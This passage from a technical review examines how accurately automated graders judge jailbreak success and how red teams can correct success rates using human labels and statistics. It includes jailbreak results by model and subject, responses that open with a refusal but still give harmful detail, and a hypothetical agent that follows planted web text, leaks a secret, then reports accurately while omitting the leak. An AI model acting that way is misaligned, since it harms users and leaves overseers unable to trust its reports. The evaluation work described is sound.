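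The filter also meant that nobody labelled a response that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the audit can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, or whether the other graders would have caught them. The researchers expected such labels to yield few surprises for the money. Biroli used 96 labels on responses that both graders had passed and found three harmful ones. Applied to all 3.8 million such responses, that 3% rate implies about 119,000 missed successes. By the same method, the two graders together caught about 29,000.

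This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three labels, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 9%. Biroli also counted partial or degraded harmful content, which a rater with a stricter definition of harm might have passed. But even 1% would mean about 38,000 misses, more than the graders caught.

The Coin Flip paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many responses were harmful. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the label rises from 1 to 5. If the number falls at every step, labels 3, 4 and 5 together can't make up more than 60% of the total.

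This slip matters because the share of harmful responses is also StrongREJECT's precision on this material. A red team could more or less trust its flags if the figure were 78%, but at 22% nearly four out of five are false alarms, which is why the researchers warn so strongly about inflated success rates. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

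The researchers offer red teams the 41 requests whose responses the graders judged most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. They apparently chose the requests and calculated the 70% from the same data, so accuracy on new responses will probably be lower. A benchmark limited to requests whose responses old graders can judge might also leave out subtler harms.

### Audits of newer graders

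The largest 2026 audit with a more recent model appears in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI. The paper tested attacks that asked for help with weapons or hacking. GPT-5.4 mini graded each response three times, once each for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as a success only if it passed all three tests. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.80.

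The graders agreed with people on 89.0% of the responses. They wrongly flagged 8 of 354 failed attacks as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%). The pattern was the opposite in the Coin Flip audit, where false alarms were the main worry. Requiring three passes is a likely reason for the misses, since a real success has three chances to be rejected.

Timm and colleagues relabelled all 84 responses on which the graders and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers, who didn't know the earlier verdicts, sided with the graders 18 times, which raised agreement from 86.0% to 89.0%. The higher figure is slightly inflated because nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which the graders and the first human label had agreed, where a second look could only have lowered agreement.

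The final human labels also show no successes among 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the most robust models. The graders flagged two of the GPT-5.5 responses, both incorrectly. The audit therefore can't measure the graders' recall on these models.

Errors varied by subject, as the findings in Coin Flip would predict. The graders missed 33% of successes in biology and 11% in hacking, and false alarms were most common in chemistry, at 7.6%. Differences between target models were small. The graders missed 24.7% of successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% against Grok 4.3.

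The graders' misses in biology may have affected the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject, which is 54 requests. False alarms rarely matter at this threshold, because a few of them can't bring an attack to 54 successes. But if the graders miss a third of real successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 48 on average and not count as universal. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four main models, although it found some in every other subject for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

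Stronger safeguards in biology are another possible explanation, though the bar there can be met, since ten expert-designed jailbreaks met it on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models. That seems right, but their argument doesn't cover comparisons between subjects. Reading all 72 responses for a few of the near misses in biology would help settle the question.

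Graders are more accurate when success is something an agent visibly does. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports checks on two judges that decided whether an attack had produced a specific effect while the agent was running. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on 94% and 98% of sampled cases, and in every disagreement the judge had marked a failed attack as a success. Half of each sample was attempts the judge had marked as successes, so about 12% and 4% of those verdicts were wrong. Successful attacks that the judges marked as failures may have been too rare to appear in samples of this size.

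The newest models have had less checking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used five judges from different companies to review 6,840 attempts that a first grader had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them, three other judges confirmed between 58% and 66%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. Without human labels, there is no way to know whether Gemini was too strict or the other four were too lenient.

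The number of judges who had to agree also changed the ranking of the three Anthropic models under attack:

| Judges who must confirm | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.5% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| At least two | 4.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 3.5% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| At least four | 2.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.4% |

Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 looked slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges were enough, but much better if four or five had to agree. A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which also complicates the comparison. Franco used the four-of-five rule and published the results under the others, so readers can see how much the choice of rule affects them.

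Franco also read a small sample of the responses that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth of confirmed responses look like false alarms because they open with a refusal or an educational framing, but most of these go on to supply what the attacker wanted. One declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco concludes that the judges were right to count these responses, and that anyone checking them has to read past the opening. This is reassuring about the confirmed cases, but there was no large-scale human audit, and the judges did not review the attempts that the first grader missed.

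### How many votes a panel is worth

Franco chose judges from five companies so that no company's blind spots would decide the result. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

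effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, but to only one if their errors are identical. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

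Errors by models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as errors by Google's three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, since the weaker models made different mistakes. But they also made more mistakes, and majority votes by the mixed panel were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

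*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss on a general labelling task, where nine judges counted for about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Neither study used jailbreaks, but the Coin Flip graders did grade them and also shared errors, so there is little reason to expect red teaming to be an exception. A unanimous panel is still better evidence than a split one, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

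### Harmful-sounding but useless answers

Even a correct verdict that a model complied can overstate the danger, because the answer may be useless. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT in 2024 to catch these empty jailbreaks. In the Coin Flip audit two years later, only 22% of the responses flagged by StrongREJECT's trained version were harmful, according to human reviewers. The reviewers also counted incorrect answers as harmful, so the share that could have helped an attacker was probably even lower.

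The weakness of the target models may explain part of this. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and Best-of-N and GCG both garble the request. Researchers call a model's loss of ability under attack the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the tax disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety. If the finding holds generally, empty jailbreaks will be less of a problem in tests of frontier models than they were in 2024.

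Wrong answers from a strong model may be harder to spot. FAR.AI's labellers were experts in red teaming, not in chemistry or biology. They counted a response to a technical request as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked it. A polished recipe with an error that made it unusable would pass. This rule is defensible for testing whether safeguards hold, since a model that gives a wrong recipe has still failed to refuse, but it can't show how much a successful attack would help anyone.

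### When success rates can be compared

Each of these audits uses a different definition of success and a different number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing rates is meaningful only if the rates measure the same thing and measure it accurately for everything under comparison.

Their own experiment shows how much the number of tries can matter. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually random answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialized jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Anyone who proposes a new attack that uses many tries should therefore show that it beats simply asking many times.

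Chouldechova and colleagues measured the 83% with an automated grader, and a false-alarm rate of just 1% would give a 39% chance of at least one false success in 50 tries. Random settings also tend to produce strange text, which is difficult to grade. Repeated asking may therefore be less effective than it appears, though the same doubt applies to the jailbreaks it was compared with.

Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. Even if a grader were perfectly accurate about whether the model answered such requests, the success rate would be a poor measure of safety.

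A grader's errors distort a comparison when they differ between the things being compared. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested for this in an experiment with four versions of an image-based attack. A person labelled 250 responses, with extra ones drawn from near the automated judge's cutoff, and agreed with the judge on only 80%. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have raised the success rate of one version by 7.2 percentage points and lowered that of another by 3.4, changing the gap between them by more than 10 points. None of the experiment's main rankings would have reversed, but rankings based on smaller gaps might have.

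Chance in training adds another difficulty because it affects which jailbreaks work best on a model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models on 25 mixtures of data, with several random starting points for each. They sampled 20 responses from each model to about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data but in separate pretraining runs (the long first stage of training). It was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of later training examples.

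The researchers also checked whether the grader had created this pattern by repeating its mistakes on similar responses. Two of them labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agreed with a kappa of 0.65 and settled disagreements by discussion. Sharing a pretraining run raised the similarity between models by 0.156 according to their labels and 0.203 according to the grader's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The effect was real, but the grader's errors had probably inflated it. The models had at most a billion parameters, so chance may matter less in the large models that companies sell. Even if every verdict is correct, a success rate from a single model is still weak evidence about the data or methods used to train it.

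## Statistical theory: how many human labels are needed

A grader's errors do less harm once a red team has measured them. The team still won't know which verdicts are wrong, but it can correct the grader's total, and people need to label only a sample of the log. These methods are older than language models, and epidemiologists, for example, use them to estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong.

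### A worked example

Suppose a red team has 100,000 transcripts, and its automated grader flags 10,000 of them as successful attacks, for a reported success rate of 10%. People read 500 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and confirm 400. They also read 500 random unflagged transcripts and find 5 successful attacks.

If the samples are typical, 80% of the 10,000 flags are right, which makes 8,000 successes. Of the 90,000 unflagged transcripts, 1%, or 900, are also successes. The corrected rate is 8,900 out of 100,000, or 8.9%.

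Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.10² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.90² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500)

or about 0.9 percentage points. If the team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would include the true rate.

If the same people had labelled 1,000 random transcripts and ignored the grader, the margin would have been about 1.8 points. Reducing it to 0.9 points would have taken about 4,200 labels, so the grader saves roughly three quarters of the labelling.

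Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, where each success that people find represents 180 transcripts, compared with only 20 for each confirmed flag. The team could therefore cut the margin slightly, to 0.8 points, by reading about 310 flagged and 690 unflagged transcripts. Because there are only five misses, the error is also larger on one side than the other, and a more careful calculation gives a range of about 8.2% to 10.1%.

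A rater who mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes would find about five "misses" in 500 transcripts of failed attacks, even if the grader had missed nothing. A second rater should therefore check those five transcripts.

### Checking only the flags

The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision. In the example this gives 10% × 0.80, or 8.0%, which leaves out the 900 missed attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this correction. Few other corrections were possible with its data, because nobody had labelled the responses that its first filter marked as safe.

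Multiplying by precision can only lower the reported success rate, so it moves the estimate in the wrong direction whenever a grader misses more successes than it falsely flags. In an extreme case from Gao, a small Qwen model used as a judge had a precision of 89% but a recall of only 6%. These figures imply that it flagged about 18 of the 596 responses, 16 of them correctly, while the human majority had counted about 270 as harmful. The success rate based on its labels would be 3.0%, and correcting for precision would lower that to 2.7%, even though the true rate was about 45%.

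### Two formulas that count misses

The Rogan-Gladen formula, from 1978, uses both of the grader's error rates. It rearranges the first section's equation for the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the grader caught an estimated 8,000 of 8,900 successes, a recall of 89.9%. It also flagged 2,000 of 91,100 failures, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Putting these rates into the formula again gives a success rate of 8.9%.

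The team has to weight each half of the sample by the size of its pile before calculating the two error rates. Half of the 1,000 labels came from the flagged pile, which holds only a tenth of the log. Without weighting, recall would seem to be 98.8%, because the grader flagged 400 of the 405 successes that people found. The false-alarm rate would seem to be 16.8%, or 100 out of 595. With these numbers, the formula gives a success rate of minus 8.3%.

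*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula and gives a margin of error that covers the uncertainty in both the log and the human labels. In one example, the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the judge's reported rate is 30%. About 200 human labels, split evenly between successes and failures, are enough for a margin of error of 5 points.

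Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the error rates at all. People label a random sample of the whole log, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the team calculates

corrected rate = grader's average + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict)

In 1,000 random transcripts from the example log, a team would expect about 20 false alarms, each with a difference of −1, and 9 misses, each with a difference of +1. The average difference is −1.1 points, and 10% minus 1.1 points is 8.9%. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

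variance = variance of grader's verdicts / transcripts graded + variance of differences / transcripts labelled

Grading is cheap, so the first part can be tiny. The second part is small if the grader and the people rarely disagree.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts a weight between zero and one, depending on how informative they are. If they are uninformative, the weight is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels. In theory, the best weight never gives a worse estimate than human labels alone.

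Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches. They proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the log, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats PPI++ in large samples. Their formulas give most of these margins for the example:

| How the team uses 1,000 human labels | Margin of error (points) |
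|---|---|
| Random sample, no grader | 1.8 |
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen | 1.2 |
| Random sample, PPI | 1.1 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 1.0 |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 0.9 |
| 310 flagged, 690 unflagged | 0.8 |

The choice of formula matters less here than the choice of transcripts, and both matter less than having a decent grader.

If the grader is poor, a Rogan-Gladen estimate can be worse than one that ignores the grader. Lee and colleagues derived how accurate a grader must be for the method to help. A grader that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be more than about 85% accurate even in the most favorable case, when half of all attempts succeed. By the same formula, it must be about 96% accurate when 5% of attempts succeed and 99% when 1% do, because with so many failures, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the few successes. They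 tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. None was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

### A published spot check, recomputed

The names of published error rates can be misleading. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, classified 933 of the 1,440 responses as unsafe, an attack success rate of 64.8%. Two experts labelled a sample of 270 responses, and the judge's verdicts matched the human labels on 234. The paper reports a precision of 94.4% for the judge, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%.

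The last two figures are shares of all 270 responses. The paper mentions 26 violations that the judge missed, and 26 is 9.6% of 270. The other 10 disagreements are 3.7% of 270. Only one table fits all the published figures:

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

A false-alarm rate is calculated from the safe responses only, so it should be 10 out of 77, or 13.0%. The miss rate should be 26 out of 193, or 13.5%. The paper describes the judge as "rarely too strict", but the judge wrongly flagged about one safe response in eight.

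The table also gives a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the human labels, the same figure the paper reports for agreement between its two experts. This may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the figure measures the judge's agreement with the human labels, in which case the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other.

Rogan-Gladen corrects the success rate from 64.8% to 70.4%, and PPI corrects it to 70.7%. Weighting the flagged and unflagged responses separately gives 71.0%, with a margin of about 4 points. Said and Sani were therefore right to warn that 64.8% is probably too low. Correcting for precision alone would have lowered the rate to 61.1%.

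Putting the mislabelled error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula also gives 70.5%, but only by coincidence. If the judge flagged 15% of a safer model's responses, the right error rates would give a true success rate of 2.7%, but the mislabelled ones would give 13.0%.

### Reusing labels for another model

Labelling a new sample for every model is expensive, so teams have a reason to reuse old labels. Suppose the red team in the worked example tests a second model, and the grader flags only 4% of its transcripts. If recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the true rate is 2.1%. Assuming instead that precision is still 80% gives 3.2%, and applying the old PPI correction of −1.1 points gives 2.9%.

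Both figures are too high because the judge's precision falls as successes become rarer. For the second model, the judge has fewer real successes to flag but raises about as many false alarms, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. Lee and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the success rate from a judge, human labels or both. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased when the success rate changed but the judge's error rates did not.

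The error rates often change from one model to the next, as the audits found. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example with two equally vulnerable models whose reported rates are 60% and 46%. Their figures imply a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. Correcting each model's reported rate with its own error rates gives the true figure of 50% for both. Correcting both with the second model's error rates gives 73% for the first and 50% for the second, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23.

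The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's J, so a mismatch between models has a larger effect when J is small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's J was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. Using one model's labels for both models in a pair reversed one comparison, making the better model look worse with apparent statistical confidence.

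Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels, which uses up some of the labels that sharing would save. Similar values of J are necessary for sharing labels but not sufficient. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both models, and sharing labels still goes wrong.

### Ruling out rare misses

Even if a sample contains no missed attacks, the full log may contain many. Suppose people read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find no successful attack. If 1% of all unflagged transcripts contained one, this would still happen 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At the usual 95% confidence, the team can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. A log with a million unflagged transcripts could still include 10,000 missed attacks.

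The number of clean transcripts a team needs is roughly 3 divided by the rate it wants to rule out. The table uses RAND's five minutes per item and $60 an hour:

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean transcripts needed | Reading time | Cost | Possible misses in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours | $1,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours | $15,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | $150,000 | 100 |

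These figures are minimums. If the reviewers find even one miss, they have to read more to rule out the same miss rate. The reviewers in *Defense-as-Skill* found no misses, but the paper cautions that its judges may still miss some attacks.

Reading the unflagged transcripts that scored closest to the grader's cutoff will usually find more misses per hour than reading at random. But it can't rule out misses among the other unflagged transcripts, so some of the reading has to be random.

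False alarms cause trouble at low rates too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, which first converts the limit into a cutoff for the judge's reported rate:

cutoff = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × limit

With the example grader and a limit of 1%, the reported rate has to be convincingly below a cutoff of 3.1%. About 2.2 points of that cutoff are false alarms. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.2%, a reported rate of 3.1% would mean a true rate of about 2.1%, twice the limit. A team that wants to show that a model is very safe therefore needs precise estimates of both its grader's false-alarm rate and its recall.

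### Related attempts

The calculations so far treat every label as fresh information. But attempts in a red-teaming log often come in families, such as one request in many wordings or one participant's repeated use of the same trick. If the members of a family tend to succeed or fail together, reading a second one adds little. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel also works for attempts:

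effective attempts = n / (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within a family)

Said and Sani wrote each of 60 requests in two languages and four versions (past, present, future and a mixture of times), then sent all eight variants to three models. The 1,440 responses therefore form 60 families of 24. If the responses were independent, the margin of error on the 64.8% success rate would be 2.5 percentage points, leaving aside the judge's errors. If the correlation within families were 0.2, the responses would give as much information as about 257 independent ones, and the margin would be 5.8 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number would be 115 and the margin 8.7 points. The paper doesn't report the correlation, so these two values are only illustrations.

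A random sample of individual transcripts gives a fair estimate of the log's success rate, even if many of the transcripts are related. The families matter more when the team wants to predict how the model would respond to new requests, because 60 requests are a small sample of what people might ask.

Correlations between attempts by the same participant also matter if the team saves effort by reading in batches. Suppose it picks 10 participants at random and reads 50 attempts by each. With a correlation of 0.2, these 500 labels give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Spreading the 500 labels over more participants would raise that number a lot.

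Fiedler estimates margins of error with the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to measure how much the result varies. The redrawing should follow the design of the evaluation. For a log with many families of related transcripts, this would mean redrawing whole families, since redrawing single transcripts would make the result look more certain than it is.

### When a grader can save only half the labels

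The grader in the worked example saves about three quarters of the reading, but that is partly because the model it grades is fairly easy to attack. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no better at its task than the model it grades can save at most half of the human labels, no matter how many transcripts it grades. They first show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the human verdicts and the judge's:

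equivalent human labels = actual human labels / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model gets its own task right. The denominator is then at least one half, so 1,000 human labels with the judge are worth at most 2,000 without it.

In safety testing, the model's score is the share of its responses that are safe. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with people exactly that often, so the limit applies to graders that are no more accurate than that. Compared with a grader that never flags anything, a real grader gains accuracy with each correct flag and loses the same amount with each false one. The limit therefore applies when half or fewer of a grader's flags are correct.

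The example grader's precision is 80%. It agrees with people on 97.1% of transcripts, which is higher than the 91.1% of attacks that fail. The squared correlation between its labels and human labels (ρ²) is 0.69, so combining its labels with 1,000 random human labels gives about as accurate an estimate as 3,300 human labels alone. The proof also assumes that people label a uniform random sample. If people instead label 500 transcripts that the grader marked as successful attacks and 500 that it marked as failed, that assumption no longer holds, and the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 4,200.

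The same grader would be less useful on a safer model. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision drops to 50% when the true success rate is about 2.4%, and below that rate it can save at most half of the labels in a random sample. Claude Opus 4.5's published success rate in Gray Swan's injection contest was 0.5%. Automated grading is therefore likely to save the fewest labels on the most robust models, unless the grader's false-alarm rate is very low.

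Dorner and colleagues also measured how much judges could at most reduce the number of human labels needed on two standard benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons. The judges cut the number by more than half only when the best models of the time graded a much weaker one. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the reduction stayed below half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

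These experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem isn't specific to them. Its limit may not apply where judging is much easier than the task. For example, checking whether an agent sent a payment is much easier than getting the agent to resist every trick. The theorem also applies to human judges. If crowdworkers stand in for experts and are less accurate than the model under test, their labels can't save more than half of the experts' work either.

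A grader can agree with people often without reducing the number of human labels a team needs. If 5% of attacks succeed and a grader flags 5% of transcripts at random, its labels will match human labels 90.5% of the time, but the team will need as many human labels as it would without the grader.

High agreement does not make uncorrected comparisons safe either. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge with agreement r can, without correction, reliably rank only models whose true rates differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). At 97.1% agreement, that is 5.8 percentage points. This is the worst case, in which all the errors raise one model's rate and lower the other's.

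### Sending doubtful cases onward

Correcting a total doesn't help a participant whose prize depends on one verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that accepts a judge model's verdict only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Each case goes first to a cheap judge, then to stronger ones if confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. A red team could send these undecided cases to human reviewers.

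The method guarantees that, among the cases it decides, the system will agree with human verdicts at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee can fail if the human labels used to set up the system happen to be unrepresentative, but the user also chooses how large a chance of failure to allow. Jung and colleagues allowed 10%.

To set the threshold, they take up to 500 cases with human labels and start with a very strict threshold, at which the judge decides only the cases it is almost certain about. They count its disagreements with the human labels and calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible, much as in the example of the 300 clean transcripts. If that rate is below 10%, they lower the threshold a little and check again, stopping at the last threshold that keeps the rate below 10%.

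The threshold is only useful if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. When Jung and colleagues asked models how sure they were, or used the probability a model assigned to its answer, the models were badly overconfident. They got better results by showing the judge a few examples of human verdicts, having it imitate five different annotators, and measuring how well the imitations agreed. This cut GPT-4's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by about half.

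They tested the system on pairs of chatbot answers, with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. With a target of 85% agreement, the system decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions. A simpler method, which picked GPT-4's threshold from the same labels without allowing for chance, met the target in only 54% of trials.

The guarantee covers agreement on all decided cases together, so a red team would need to change it before relying on it. If 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that confidently calls every attack a failure would meet a 90% agreement target while missing every success. Separate targets for flagged and unflagged transcripts would help, though the target for unflagged transcripts would have to be very strict. Even with 500 labels and no disagreements, the method could guarantee only about 99.5% agreement.

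The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It held up when Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on some models' answers and tested them on other models' answers, but nobody had designed those answers to fool the judge. In a contest, people try to fool the judge, so a threshold set on last month's attacks may not hold for this month's.

The undecided cases can also add up to a lot of work. If people had reviewed 37% of the 67,634 submissions in Gray Swan's injection contest, they would have read about 25,000, which would have taken nearly 2,100 hours at five minutes each. Many would have been hard for people too. In the chatbot comparisons, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90% on the decided ones.

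### The UK institute's framework for graders

Error rates show how often a grader and people disagree, but not why. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a framework for finding out, which the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page describes as assessing a grader while also answering the main research question. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as a sum of several influences:

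tendency to score high = baseline + grader's strictness or leniency + quality of the tested model + any special effect of this grader on this model

For yes-or-no verdicts, the left side is the log-odds of a yes. A statistical program estimates all the parts at once from the same scores. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each part, which is useful when there are few human labels.

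Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Florence, who grades 100 responses from two models and compares her scores with an automated grader's. Their analysis shows that the automated grader gives lower scores than she does, and that one of the models is better. A grader that is equally strict with both models doesn't change which one scores higher. The last term in the sum covers graders that are stricter with one model than the other, such as one that favors models from its own family.

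In another example, agreement among the graders is worse than chance. Most of the disagreement disappears once the analysis adjusts for each grader's average strictness, so the graders mostly ranked the responses alike but used different parts of the scale. A team could therefore adjust a grader's scores or instructions and keep using that grader. Adjusting the scores wouldn't have helped if the disagreement had been random.

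Said and Sani found a possible case of a grader favoring a model from its own family. On a subset of 150 responses, their Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses safe. The percentages fit 50 responses per model, so the difference may be only four responses. Dubois and colleagues' method would probably give a range from almost no favoritism to a lot, which describes the evidence more fairly than a gap of 8 points.

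The framework can also account for related attempts, for example by giving each request its own difficulty. HiBayES, a companion method from the institute, is designed for this kind of nested data, and its software includes the models from the grader framework.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it works on a real red-teaming log. The method also can't make up for missing labels. If people have read only five attacks that the grader missed, the estimate of what makes it miss them will be very uncertain under any model. Because the framework treats people as another group of graders, it can measure how far their verdicts differ from the software's, but the team still has to decide whose verdicts to treat as correct.

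## Institute case reports: reviewing long agent transcripts

Correcting a grader's total depends on people who can read a transcript and judge it correctly. It is reasonable to expect this for a chatbot's reply, but an agent's transcript may contain hundreds of steps. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published accounts of how they review transcripts this long. Most of their material comes from tests of what agents can do, in which nobody was attacking the agent, so only part of it applies to red teaming.

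### Why long transcripts are harder to grade

Suppose the museum replaces its chatbot with an agent that also restocks the gift shop. A supplier's web page contains planted text that asks for the prize's hiding place. At step 212 of 300, the agent emails the supplier the hiding place. It then finishes restocking and reports that it has ordered 40 plush dinosaurs. The report is accurate but doesn't mention the email, so a rater who reads only the last page will conclude that nothing went wrong.

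Finding step 212 takes time. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked every error in agents' transcripts, taking about 30 minutes per transcript for research questions and 40 minutes for software bugs. Four rounds of checking raised the total time per transcript to roughly 110 and 120 minutes. A yes-or-no verdict should be quicker than a list of errors, but the five minutes that RAND's graders spent on a biology answer is probably far too short for an agent's transcript.

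The transcripts of failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (very roughly 49,000 words), which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary pace. A language model therefore read each transcript first and suggested where the errors might be, and one annotator checked its suggestions. This saves a lot of time, but an annotator who starts from suggested passages is less likely to find errors elsewhere.

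Evidence is also scattered over many steps, and people disagree about which step matters. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that had caused an agent to fail. When two students annotated the same transcript, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Reviewers would probably agree more often on whether an attack worked, because that is easier to decide than what caused a failure. Models also have trouble with long transcripts, and in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of the transcripts.

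A grader that sees only the final reply has less to read but can miss the failure completely. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the work of a simulated support agent. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged faultless runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 faultless runs. Real transcripts are much messier than those from a scripted support desk, so perfect scores are unlikely elsewhere, but the comparison with faultless runs is worth copying.

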